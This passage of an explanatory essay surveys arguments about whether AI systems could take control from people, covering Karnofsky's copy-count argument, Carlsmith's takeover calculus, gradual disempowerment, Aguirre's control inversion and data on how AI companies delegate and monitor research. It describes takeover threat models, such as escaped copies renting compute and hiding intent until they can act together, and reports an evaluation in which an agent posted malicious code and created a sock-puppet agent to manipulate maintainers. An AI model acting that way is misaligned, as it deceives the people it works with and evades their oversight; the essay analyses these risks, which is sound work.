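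The unequal start weakens the chess comparison, so those who hold this view have to explain how a system could catch up. Skill can make up for some shortage of resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal writes that the usual way to even up a game is for the stronger player to start with fewer pieces. A system could also use people's resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, suggested in the discussion of Grace's post that an AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, with an AI system advising one of them and ending up in charge, rather than like robots fighting humans. Because the system would be using some of the world's armies, it would not have to match them with forces of its own.

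Perhaps Lee's best objection is that people facing a rogue AI could ask other AI systems for help, just as a person who doesn't want to lose to a chess engine can run a copy of the same engine and play the moves it recommends. The rogue AI would then have to outwit people advised by the second-best AI. Whether this would protect anyone depends partly on how far behind the second-best system is and on whether it would take the people's side.

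### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that those other systems would offer much protection. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he argues that AI systems could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if none of them were smarter than a person. He assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to do this, and sets aside why they would want to.

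His argument relies on the difference between the cost of creating an AI system and the cost of running it. Developers train a system once, using a vast amount of computing power. Running the finished system takes much less, so the computers that trained it could then run a great many copies. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do roughly any intellectual task that a person could do working remotely. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second:

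10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years

The same computers could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky points out that this is more than 1,000 times the number of people at Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the number in the US armed forces, including reserves. It is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy thought at human speed and never rested, it could work about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so the copies would do the work of over a billion people.

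The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If training took a thousandth as much computing power, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power to reason well, there would be 3 million. Karnofsky chose figures for a system that arrives around 2036. He says the report's central estimates, which imply a later date, would give a larger number of copies.

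People would still far outnumber 300 million copies, so the argument also depends on the number of copies growing. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, as highly paid engineers and traders do, and to spend it on more hardware. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

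Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the servers, but he expects the systems to find somewhere safe to operate, for example by recruiting human allies who rent property for them. Until then, he expects most of them to behave well, much as a population before a revolution mostly avoids hopeless attacks on the government until it sees a chance to act together. He thinks restricting the number of copies would not remove the danger, since one escaped copy could rent or steal the computing power to make more.

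Being better than any individual does not guarantee victory over a state or a large company, which is a difficulty for the original argument. Karnofsky's version avoids this because his AI systems would themselves be a large organisation, but they would have to keep cooperating to have that advantage. He argues that a balance of power between companies and governments would not help if their AI systems were all willing to cooperate against people, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of humans. He says little about why they would cooperate, beyond observing that they would have many ways to communicate.

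Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay, considers whether AI systems would act together against people. Copies of one system are likely, but not certain, to share goals. If each copy wanted power for itself, the copies would be rivals, like clones of a selfish psychopath. Systems from different companies might have different goals, and some might be loyal to people. They could still make a deal if each expected to gain from it, although sharing power would leave less for each. If the companies used similar training methods, the same fault might appear in all their systems at once. Carlsmith also points out that systems could disempower people without a common plan, if each separately stopped following instructions.

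### Catastrophe without domination

Bostrom and Karnofsky both describe the defeat of all humanity, but Kaj Sotala thinks the danger begins well before that. His *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) introduces a weaker condition, the major strategic advantage. A system has one if its technological and other advantages are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously harm human well-being around the world and cause at least 10 million deaths.

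A system could meet this condition without being able to rule anything, for example by starting a war that destroyed much of civilisation and the system with it. It also wouldn't have to be superintelligent. Sotala argues that it would need only a few "crucial capabilities", at a level that depends on how good the world's defences are. He adds that human intelligence is already enough to do enormous damage, since anyone with authority over a major nuclear arsenal could start a world war. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes a similar point about a chess engine that misjudges some unusual drawn positions but can still easily beat any human player in an ordinary game.

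The weaker condition is more useful to anyone trying to prevent disasters, but it gives less support to the conclusion that an AI would control what happens. A country with a large nuclear arsenal can kill tens of millions of people, yet it cannot decide how other countries govern themselves, or even reliably win its own wars. The power to destroy does give its holder some influence through threats. Sotala suggests that a catastrophe could also weaken institutions and make coordination harder, leaving people less able to control the next dangerous system.

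Sotala also argues that a system might not wait until victory was certain. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance if it prepared for another year. With no rivals, it would do better to wait. But if there is a 90% chance that a rival system will move first and shut it out, waiting leaves it with a 5% chance, so it does better to act now. Sotala imagines a world with many such systems, in which each makes a desperate attempt to take over because it fears the others. People might defeat them all and still suffer terrible losses.

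*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage, one of which is a gradual build-up of power. The four can also combine, as when a system that has slowly acquired a great deal of power later finds a way to make itself much more capable. The idea of decisive advantage therefore does not depend on a sudden jump, although most accounts of it include one.

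### How easy takeover would have to be

Whether a system would act at poor odds depends on what it could expect if it did nothing. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what would make an attempted takeover rational from the system's point of view. Besides being able to plan, the system must care about results over a long enough period to win power and then use it. Beyond that, the decision depends on its incentives, which he divides into five factors. Carlsmith describes these in words, but if the system weighs outcomes by their probability, as he assumes, it will attempt a takeover when:

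*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *A* is how much the system values the world it would then control, which Carlsmith calls its ambition. *I* is its inhibitions, or how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. *F* is the value it places on trying and failing, and *B* is the value of its best option that doesn't involve a takeover.

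Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She would have an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. If she likes her job, dislikes stealing and fears prison, she will probably stay honest, even though $10 million would help with almost anything she might want.

In one of Bostrom's best-known examples, a system with the goal of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Suppose the system gives 100 points to a world where it is sure the paperclip exists, 99 to one where it is slightly unsure, and 0 to one where people switch it off and destroy the paperclip. Ignoring any inhibitions it has, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. A system with the goal of making as many paperclips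 as possible might give 100 points to controlling the world and only 1 to ordinary factory work, so it should attempt a takeover at any chance above 1%.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoid this kind of calculation by assuming that the system could take over very easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, *p* is close to 1 and it hardly matters how bad failure would be. If there are many routes, the system can probably find one that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions, so *I* is close to zero. The condition then reduces to *A* > *B*, and the system needs only a slight preference for being in charge. Almost any long-term goal might produce that preference, because more power usually helps at least a little. The assumption is somewhat stronger than Bostrom's definition, which requires only that the holder could achieve world domination.

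So the ease of takeover explains both why a system could take control and why it would choose to. Carlsmith finds the situation extremely frightening if the assumption is true, and suspects that many sceptics don't believe a system would ever be that capable.

If success is uncertain, the details of the system's goals start to matter. A system with modest ambitions and a tolerable alternative may have good reason to cooperate. If there are only a few routes to power, such as deceiving its operators or breaking into data centres, then training it to avoid those actions might be enough, even if the training is imprecise. The state the world would be in after a takeover also matters. Carlsmith observes that someone might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom if it were handed to them, but lose interest if the only way to get it was to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland.

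A weaker system could still be dangerous. One reader of Carlsmith's framework expected AI systems to place almost no value (*B*) on the peaceful alternative, because their goals would barely overlap with human ones. If *B* is near zero, even a small chance of success could justify an attempt. The reader also expected a system to choose plans that looked harmless while slowly shifting the balance of power in its favour.

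In his later essay, Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities rose very quickly. But he does not think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have improved cybersecurity and would be helping to monitor the superintelligence, and rival companies would have strong systems of their own. It is unclear how much an advantage in quality would help against large numbers of fast systems that are only somewhat better than people.

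Carlsmith is therefore fairly hopeful about avoiding a single dominant system. He is less hopeful about avoiding what he calls global vulnerability conditions, in which people keep control only as long as their AI systems choose not to take it or their efforts to restrain those systems succeed. Using AI systems to guard against a dominant one could create this vulnerability, because people would then depend on those systems.

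Barnett, who made the pessimistic case about wages, is more optimistic about takeover. In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, he argues that a system with unusual goals could get much of what it wants by selling its services and buying what it needs, without the waste and risk of a war. He expects future conflicts to be between mixed groups of people and AI systems, because machines have no strong reason to unite against humans. He also argues that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile, since the gains over a compromise might shrink as fast as the waste and risk.

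Kokotajlo replied that Barnett was mostly denying that takeover would be easy. He also thought Barnett was wrong to concentrate on violence. AI systems might spread an ideology that led people to serve them willingly, or lobby for laws that let them make the planet unliveable. Barnett doubted such extreme cases were realistic, but he conceded that his argument does not cover a lawful and peaceful process in which people hand over control voluntarily.

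## The case that control passes gradually, without a fight

Barnett conceded that his argument does not cover people who hand over control lawfully and voluntarily, and some researchers think people could lose control this way. A superior system could gain control without defeating anyone, because people who let it make decisions would do better than people who didn't. A company that let it choose investments would grow faster than its rivals, and a government that took its advice would negotiate better treaties. Each choice to rely on the system could make sense for whoever made it, but together these choices could leave people with little say in what happens.

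This view needs fewer assumptions than the case for a decisive advantage. It doesn't require a secret plan, a sudden jump in capability or an alliance among AI systems. It may not even require an AI that is better than people at everything, since Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some control through systems far below superintelligence. But it does assume that people would keep delegating even once they could see that they were losing control.

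### The argument from inferiority

AI Impacts divides its argument from inferiority into five steps:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
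5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

An AI better than people at everything would also be better at making decisions, but that is a stronger reason to hand over some decisions than others. Competence matters in driving, where AI Impacts suggests that human control may soon become a disadvantage and rare. It matters less in an election, because people vote to have a say, not because each voter is the best available judge. People could therefore keep many political decisions however good the machines became. But a minister choosing a policy relies on forecasts, costings and legal drafts, and competence matters in all of those.

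The third step is less peaceful, because AI systems make decisions that nobody meant to give them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example that Christiano described from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the people in charge of the code got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The decision was theirs to make, and the agent tried to manipulate them into deciding in its favour.

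The fourth step is the weakest, because people already leave decisions to software that makes them far better than people do, and they haven't lost control. A few decisions, such as what to aim for and whom to dismiss, can govern all the others. People would lose control only if AI systems also made those few decisions, or if people could no longer make them well.

In a comparison quoted by AI Impacts, Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, shows how the second of these could happen. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies and cannot tell an honest candidate from one who merely interviews well. He makes the most important decision himself, yet he has little control over what happens to his company.

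The final step concerns whether the result would be bad, which is a separate question from who controls it.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose the governing decisions as well. They argue that economies, cultures and states produce much of what people want because people influence them in two ways. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because an economy needs workers, a belief needs believers and an army needs soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Machines that replaced human labour and thought would weaken both kinds.

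In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to paying workers. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies do well by selling what those people want. If AI systems did the work, most of this money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to provide what workers wanted to buy.

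Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. AI workers are cheap to copy, and employers pay no payroll tax or minimum wage for them. Young people would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might still live well on investments or benefits while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. Output would be rising fast, so the usual statistics would show nothing wrong. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people would struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

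Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas and customs, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. Harmful ideologies still spread, but this limited how much damage they could do before they collapsed. If AI systems wrote, recommended and eventually read most of what circulated, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. It is weak evidence that culture can do without people, because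 Sydney spread largely through human fascination with it.

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. AI systems could supply the revenue, do much of the policing, and predict protests and stop them early. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

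The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from what political scientists call rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is one exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when the state depends somewhat less on its citizens. However, Norway still needed human taxpayers, officials and soldiers. No country has yet tested whether voters would keep their power if the state did not need them at all.

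### How loss in one system spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which these systems keep one another in check can also work against people. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes. Companies that made their money from AI would have a similar reason to oppose limits on it, and more money to do so as they grew.

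Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could make up for low wages by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income, but it would then no longer need its citizens' taxes. If it also regulated AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, it would gain influence over what they read and believed.

These mechanisms are plausible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't estimate how strong they are or how fast they would work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether people would notice they were losing control in time to resist.

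*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a gap in the argument, because building AI takes enormous investment, which depends on customers with money and on stable governments. If mass unemployment caused a slump or a political revolt, progress might stop while people still had the power to change course.

### The slow chief executive

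The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, thinks control would fail even if institutions kept working. He argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that AI will "more and more absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, rather than giving power to its user as a tool does. If he is right, the company or country that first built superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

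He asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her fast-growing company. While her staff work a 40-hour week, she experiences 48 minutes. At two minutes a page, she can read 24 pages about everything they did that week. While she sleeps for what feels like eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, the equivalent of ten working weeks.

She therefore has two problems. Her bandwidth is too low, so she knows about a shrinking fraction of what the company does. She is also too slow, so a question she considers for an hour holds up her staff for 50 hours, even if she understands it perfectly. In issue 435 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark of Anthropic writes that the staff then develop well-meaning ways to bypass her so that the company can work at its own pace. Nobody rebels, and she may still hold her title and sign the accounts.

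Aguirre takes meaningful control to mean that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The slow executive might keep the formal authority to do the last four, but if she didn't understand the system, she would rarely know when to use that authority.

The analogy is weaker as an argument that slow people can never control fast organisations. A company board may meet only a few times a year and still dismiss a chief executive. Legislatures take years to pass laws that bind companies whose products change every month. Both control others through goals, budgets, rules and the threat of dismissal, without approving each decision. But they rely on auditors, journalists and courts that can keep up with the companies. Only other AI systems could keep up with a superintelligence, and people would then have to know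 whether to trust those systems.

The staff in the analogy also have goals of their own, since human employees want promotions and get impatient. An AI system that wanted to remain under control could instead pick out the few decisions its owner cared about and wait for an answer. Aguirre replies that even with perfect alignment, the gap in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless. That seems right if control means following what the system does, but it is less clear if control means getting the results one wants. A patient, for example, can choose whether to have surgery even though she can't direct it.

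Unlike the executive, people could slow the system down or make it stop and wait for approval. Aguirre expects competition to prevent this, because anyone who waited would lose to competitors who didn't. He accepts that developers might build a controllable superintelligence by proving mathematically that it has certain properties and expanding its abilities gradually. But he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how they work now.

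### Christiano's essay and his warning

Christiano wrote in 2014, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, that people would find it increasingly hard to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work. The best-known early version of the gradual view is his *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes how things might go wrong under something close to "business as usual". In the first part, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and society loses the ability to steer towards what it actually wants. In the second, AI systems that seek influence become common because seeking influence helps them spread, and they eventually come into conflict with people.

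Some readers took this to mean that AI would take over without force. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that by then all effective armies would be robotic, so AI systems would hold military power that people couldn't overcome. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about the end state, and said he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. He had focused on an earlier stage because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome. So even if control passed without a fight, AI systems could use force afterwards to keep it.

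Shulman also doubted that the middle stage would last. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI systems would use them to build better ones and undo the damage, while people who could no longer undo it would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the situation would probably get worse quickly, and guessed that an open takeover might come about a year after people lost control. If they are right, the gradual view describes the start of the process better than the end.

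In 2019, Christiano's median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, but he is now much more worried. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" as people do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This definition covers a peaceful handover as well as a violent one. He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

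In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless developers slow down. These are one expert's judgements, although few people have thought about the question for longer. They mainly concern a rapid rise in capability during which people lose control of the systems they are building, so they support the worry about losing control more than the idea that institutions would decay slowly over decades.

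### How much AI companies already delegate

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research they delegate to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the research AI systems do, how well the company oversees them and how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reported the results. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from high-level instructions while people only supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research and development, but did none of it fully autonomously.

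Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. It delegated much of the measuring to Claude, which investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated the work was.

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed, and its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes their performance as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

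All these figures describe who does the work, and people can delegate work while still making the decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The argument from inferiority holds only if AI systems take over these governing decisions, and at OpenAI they have not done so.

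But those who do the work influence the decisions. Someone who chooses between two experiments depends on whoever designed them and summarised the results. People can also check very little for themselves, according to Anthropic's oversight figures. Automated monitors examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another automated system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and human reviewers see the 50 or so with the highest priority, or one in 2,000. Anthropic hasn't necessarily lost control, since tax inspectors also examine only the most suspicious cases, but people's control depends on how well an automated system picks the cases they see.

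### Whether people could take decisions back

Owners can take back what they delegate. An investor can fire her fund manager, and a company can cancel its software contracts. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down together, which implies that the companies can still choose how much to delegate. If people own the AI systems, as Grace expects, they also decide how to spend the gains.

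The usual reply is that companies that take decisions back from AI systems will fall behind competitors that don't. Suppose half the companies in an industry require human approval for every important decision and grow by 5% a year, while the other half let AI systems decide and grow by 10%. If the two halves start out the same size, the cautious half will have about a third of the industry after 15 years and about 9% after 50. AI systems would then make most of the industry's decisions, even though nobody forced any company to hand them over.

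This example leaves out the benefits of human approval. Approval is often useful today, because an agent that fails at three-quarters of its coding tasks needs someone to catch its mistakes. If an AI were better than people at everything, people would catch few unintentional mistakes that it missed, and their approval would mainly guard against an AI with the wrong goals. That benefit might never appear in a company's accounts, even if it mattered enormously to everyone else.

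Governments could remove the disadvantage by imposing the same rule on every company, much as minimum-wage laws stop employers from undercutting one another. But countries also compete, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence and economic planning to fall behind states that give AI more authority. An international agreement could solve this, though each government would have to trust the others to keep it.

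Taking work back from AIs also gets harder in practice the longer people wait. If people stop training as engineers or doctors, no one will be qualified to take over that work. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that some AI agents may embed themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, so that switching them off would do serious harm. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that by then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

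*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to avoid this by keeping AI systems under direct human authority and giving them duties like those of a lawyer or financial adviser. They would have to be loyal to the people they served, be open about what they did and get informed consent for important decisions. They would also help people forecast the consequences. People would then keep the governing decisions without having to make all the others. However, someone would have to enforce these duties, as with the ones that Salib and Goldstein propose. Waiting for informed consent would also slow these systems down, so the rules would have to apply to their competitors as well.

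Ownership has a similar limitation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Owners who could not judge what their systems were doing would be in the position of Cotra's eight-year-old. Owners who could still judge what their systems were doing would keep real control, but everyone else might then lose control to them.

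## The case that power depends on more than capability

Some critics of the argument think that most power comes from position, not ability. A judge, for example, has power over the lawyers in front of her because of her office, not because she is cleverer than they are. These critics accept that AI systems may become very capable, but they doubt that capability decides the most important contests. They think even a brilliant machine would have only as much power as people and institutions gave it.

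### Limits outside the machine

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while control stays mainly with people and organisations. They think the debate about superintelligence focuses too much on intelligence and too little on power. The paper defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment", which means power to do things rather than power over people.

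Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe their power mainly to tools and accumulated knowledge. Someone from the Stone Age had much the same brain as a modern political analyst, but could not have predicted an election. They see AI as another tool, so when it improves, the people who use it become more capable too. They therefore see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

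*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, objects that this is true by construction, because if the comparison is always with a person plus an AI, every improvement in AI counts for the human side. It gives the example of chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for about two decades that a person and a computer playing as a team could beat the strongest computer alone, but by around 2013 the human partner had become useless.

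Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a chess player can now hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think chess is unusual. Narayanan's slide presentation, which shares the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, lists three limits on human performance. Chess players are limited by computation, medical researchers lack knowledge that only experiments can supply, and writing has limits of its own that more computing power would not remove. He and Kapoor have made predictions about forecasting and persuasion that test their view that most tasks are not like chess.

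If an AI were better than people at every task, people could share in its power only if it did what they wanted. A hospital that owns an excellent diagnostic system can cure more patients, but if the system began to pursue its own aims, the hospital could no longer count the system's abilities as its own. So anyone who claims that AI makes people more powerful is already assuming that people control it.

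Narayanan and Kapoor make a better argument in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They point out that AI affects the world only when someone deploys it, and that deployment depends on safety tests, customers' habits, company structures and the law. Many limits on an AI's power are therefore external to it. A system that becomes more capable by rewriting its own code is still subject to the same aviation regulations, for example. This is why they say little about self-improvement, which is central to Bostrom's account of how a system could gain a decisive advantage.

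They give several examples of such limits. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes have serious consequences. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this does not seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at anything in particular.

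In radiology, a tool's effects depend on more than its capability. Doctors face malpractice claims, professional codes and rules about medical devices, and software that reads scans better removes none of these. But such software does not lobby health ministers or advise hospitals on how to reorganise. A system better than people at everything could do both, so it might weaken limits that have held against narrower tools.

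### How firm the outside limits are

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the example of self-driving cars. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The cars may have taken so long because they learned inefficiently, which self-improvement could fix. The same would apply to learning about people. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a system that learned efficiently enough might discover a lot about society from them without running any experiments.

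This reply works better for some limits than for others. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. A system that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years for the same trials. It could shorten them if it needed fewer patients to reach the same confidence, but it could not find out in a week whether a drug is safe to take for five years. It would also need a regulator's approval, unless it ignored the law or changed it.

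Narayanan and Kapoor want people to deliberately strengthen the outside limits on AI through audits, monitoring and the security principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. They think people can control AI in these ways even if its goals are imperfect, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level. It doubts that they would hold against a much more capable opponent, because ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and cannot overturn the legal system.

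How quickly people adopt AI also varies. According to the 2025 guide, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day, which supports the view that people can have access to a capability for a long time without using it much. But AI companies have moved much faster in their own work, as Anthropic's figures on delegated research show. They need few permissions to reorganise their own laboratories. The outside limits may therefore be strongest in places like hospitals and control towers and weakest where people use AI to build better AI.

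Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively. They also don't try to predict what would follow the world of advanced AI they describe, which they compare to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. AI Futures Project answers the charge of incoherence with a parody in which similar reasoning "proves" that no machine, not even a jumbo jet, can be larger than a person, because size could mean height, weight or volume.

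Their case is therefore mainly about how slowly people would come to depend on very capable systems. It gives good reasons to expect a delay, which would leave time to respond. It has much less bearing on what would happen if a system better than people at everything were already at work throughout the economy.

### Who gets to the top among people

A different argument starts from the people who now hold power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel admits that, by his definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

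If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He thinks people draw the wrong lesson from games such as Go and Diplomacy, because designers made those games to reward strategic reasoning. Outside such games, power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because the US government gives him a great deal of authority, and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate.

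Research on ability and success partly supports him. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) combined the results of studies that followed people over time and found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence test scores and income, which means that differences in scores account for only about 4% of the variation in income. But income is a poor measure of power, so studies of people in powerful jobs are more useful.

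Sweden has unusually good data on the abilities of men who run companies, because its armed forces tested nearly all young men for decades. Conscripts took a cognitive test at about 18, and a psychologist interviewed them to judge qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the results for more than a million men with records of who later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population on the cognitive test, and in the top 5% on a combined measure of cognitive ability, interview score and height.

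These men were well above average, but about one Swedish man in six did at least as well on the cognitive test as the median chief executive. For every chief executive of a large company, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer also found more than 100 men in managerial jobs with a better combination of traits than the median chief executive. Ability seems to have helped men become candidates, but something else decided which of them got the job.

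Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. On average, they scored significantly higher than the people they represented on both the cognitive test and leadership. They also scored higher than their own siblings, so a privileged upbringing does not explain the difference. Patel is right that power does not go to the cleverest, but these results count against the idea that ability hardly matters.

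Neither result is strong evidence about a system far outside the human range. If the correlation between test scores and income were 0.2 everywhere, a person one standard deviation above average in test scores would have an expected income 0.2 standard deviations above average, and a system ten standard deviations above average would have an expected income two standard deviations above average. That is a good income, but it would hardly change the world. There is no reason, though, to trust the correlation that far outside the range in which it was measured. Similarly, a study that compared chimpanzees only with one another could not explain why humans run companies and chimpanzees do not.

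*AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, also disagrees with Patel. It points out that powerful people cannot raise their own intelligence by much, so they hire physicists instead. Intelligence would then be necessary for power but not sufficient, since a person also needs courage and goals. An AI would not need courage, its users would give it goals, and it could hire people and other AI systems. This argument explains why the powerful want clever people around them, but the physicists in the example work for the president, and an AI that someone owns starts out in the same position.

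### Why groups gain more from intelligence

Patel also argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national success. Much of the benefit of one person's intelligence goes to others, because societies with more able people cooperate and save more, and can build things as complicated as semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire.

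This is less reassuring about an AI than it would be about a lone genius like Trevithick, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same system, as Karnofsky's calculation assumes. One reader of the forum version of Patel's essay imagined copies that combined a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people and worked together on shared goals. The reader thought human power goes to whoever can direct other people because no one person has all the necessary skills. A group of copies could have all those skills and would have less need for a leader good at managing rivals.

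Patel himself expects something like this. He thinks automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". His essay argues against a different scenario, in which a single AI gains power by scheming and outthinking everyone. That leaves open the possibility that AI gains power gradually, and perhaps makes it seem more likely, since a company that needs no human staff would escape most of the constraints that Grace's critics think keep corporations in check.

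### Davis, Bensinger and the size of the gap

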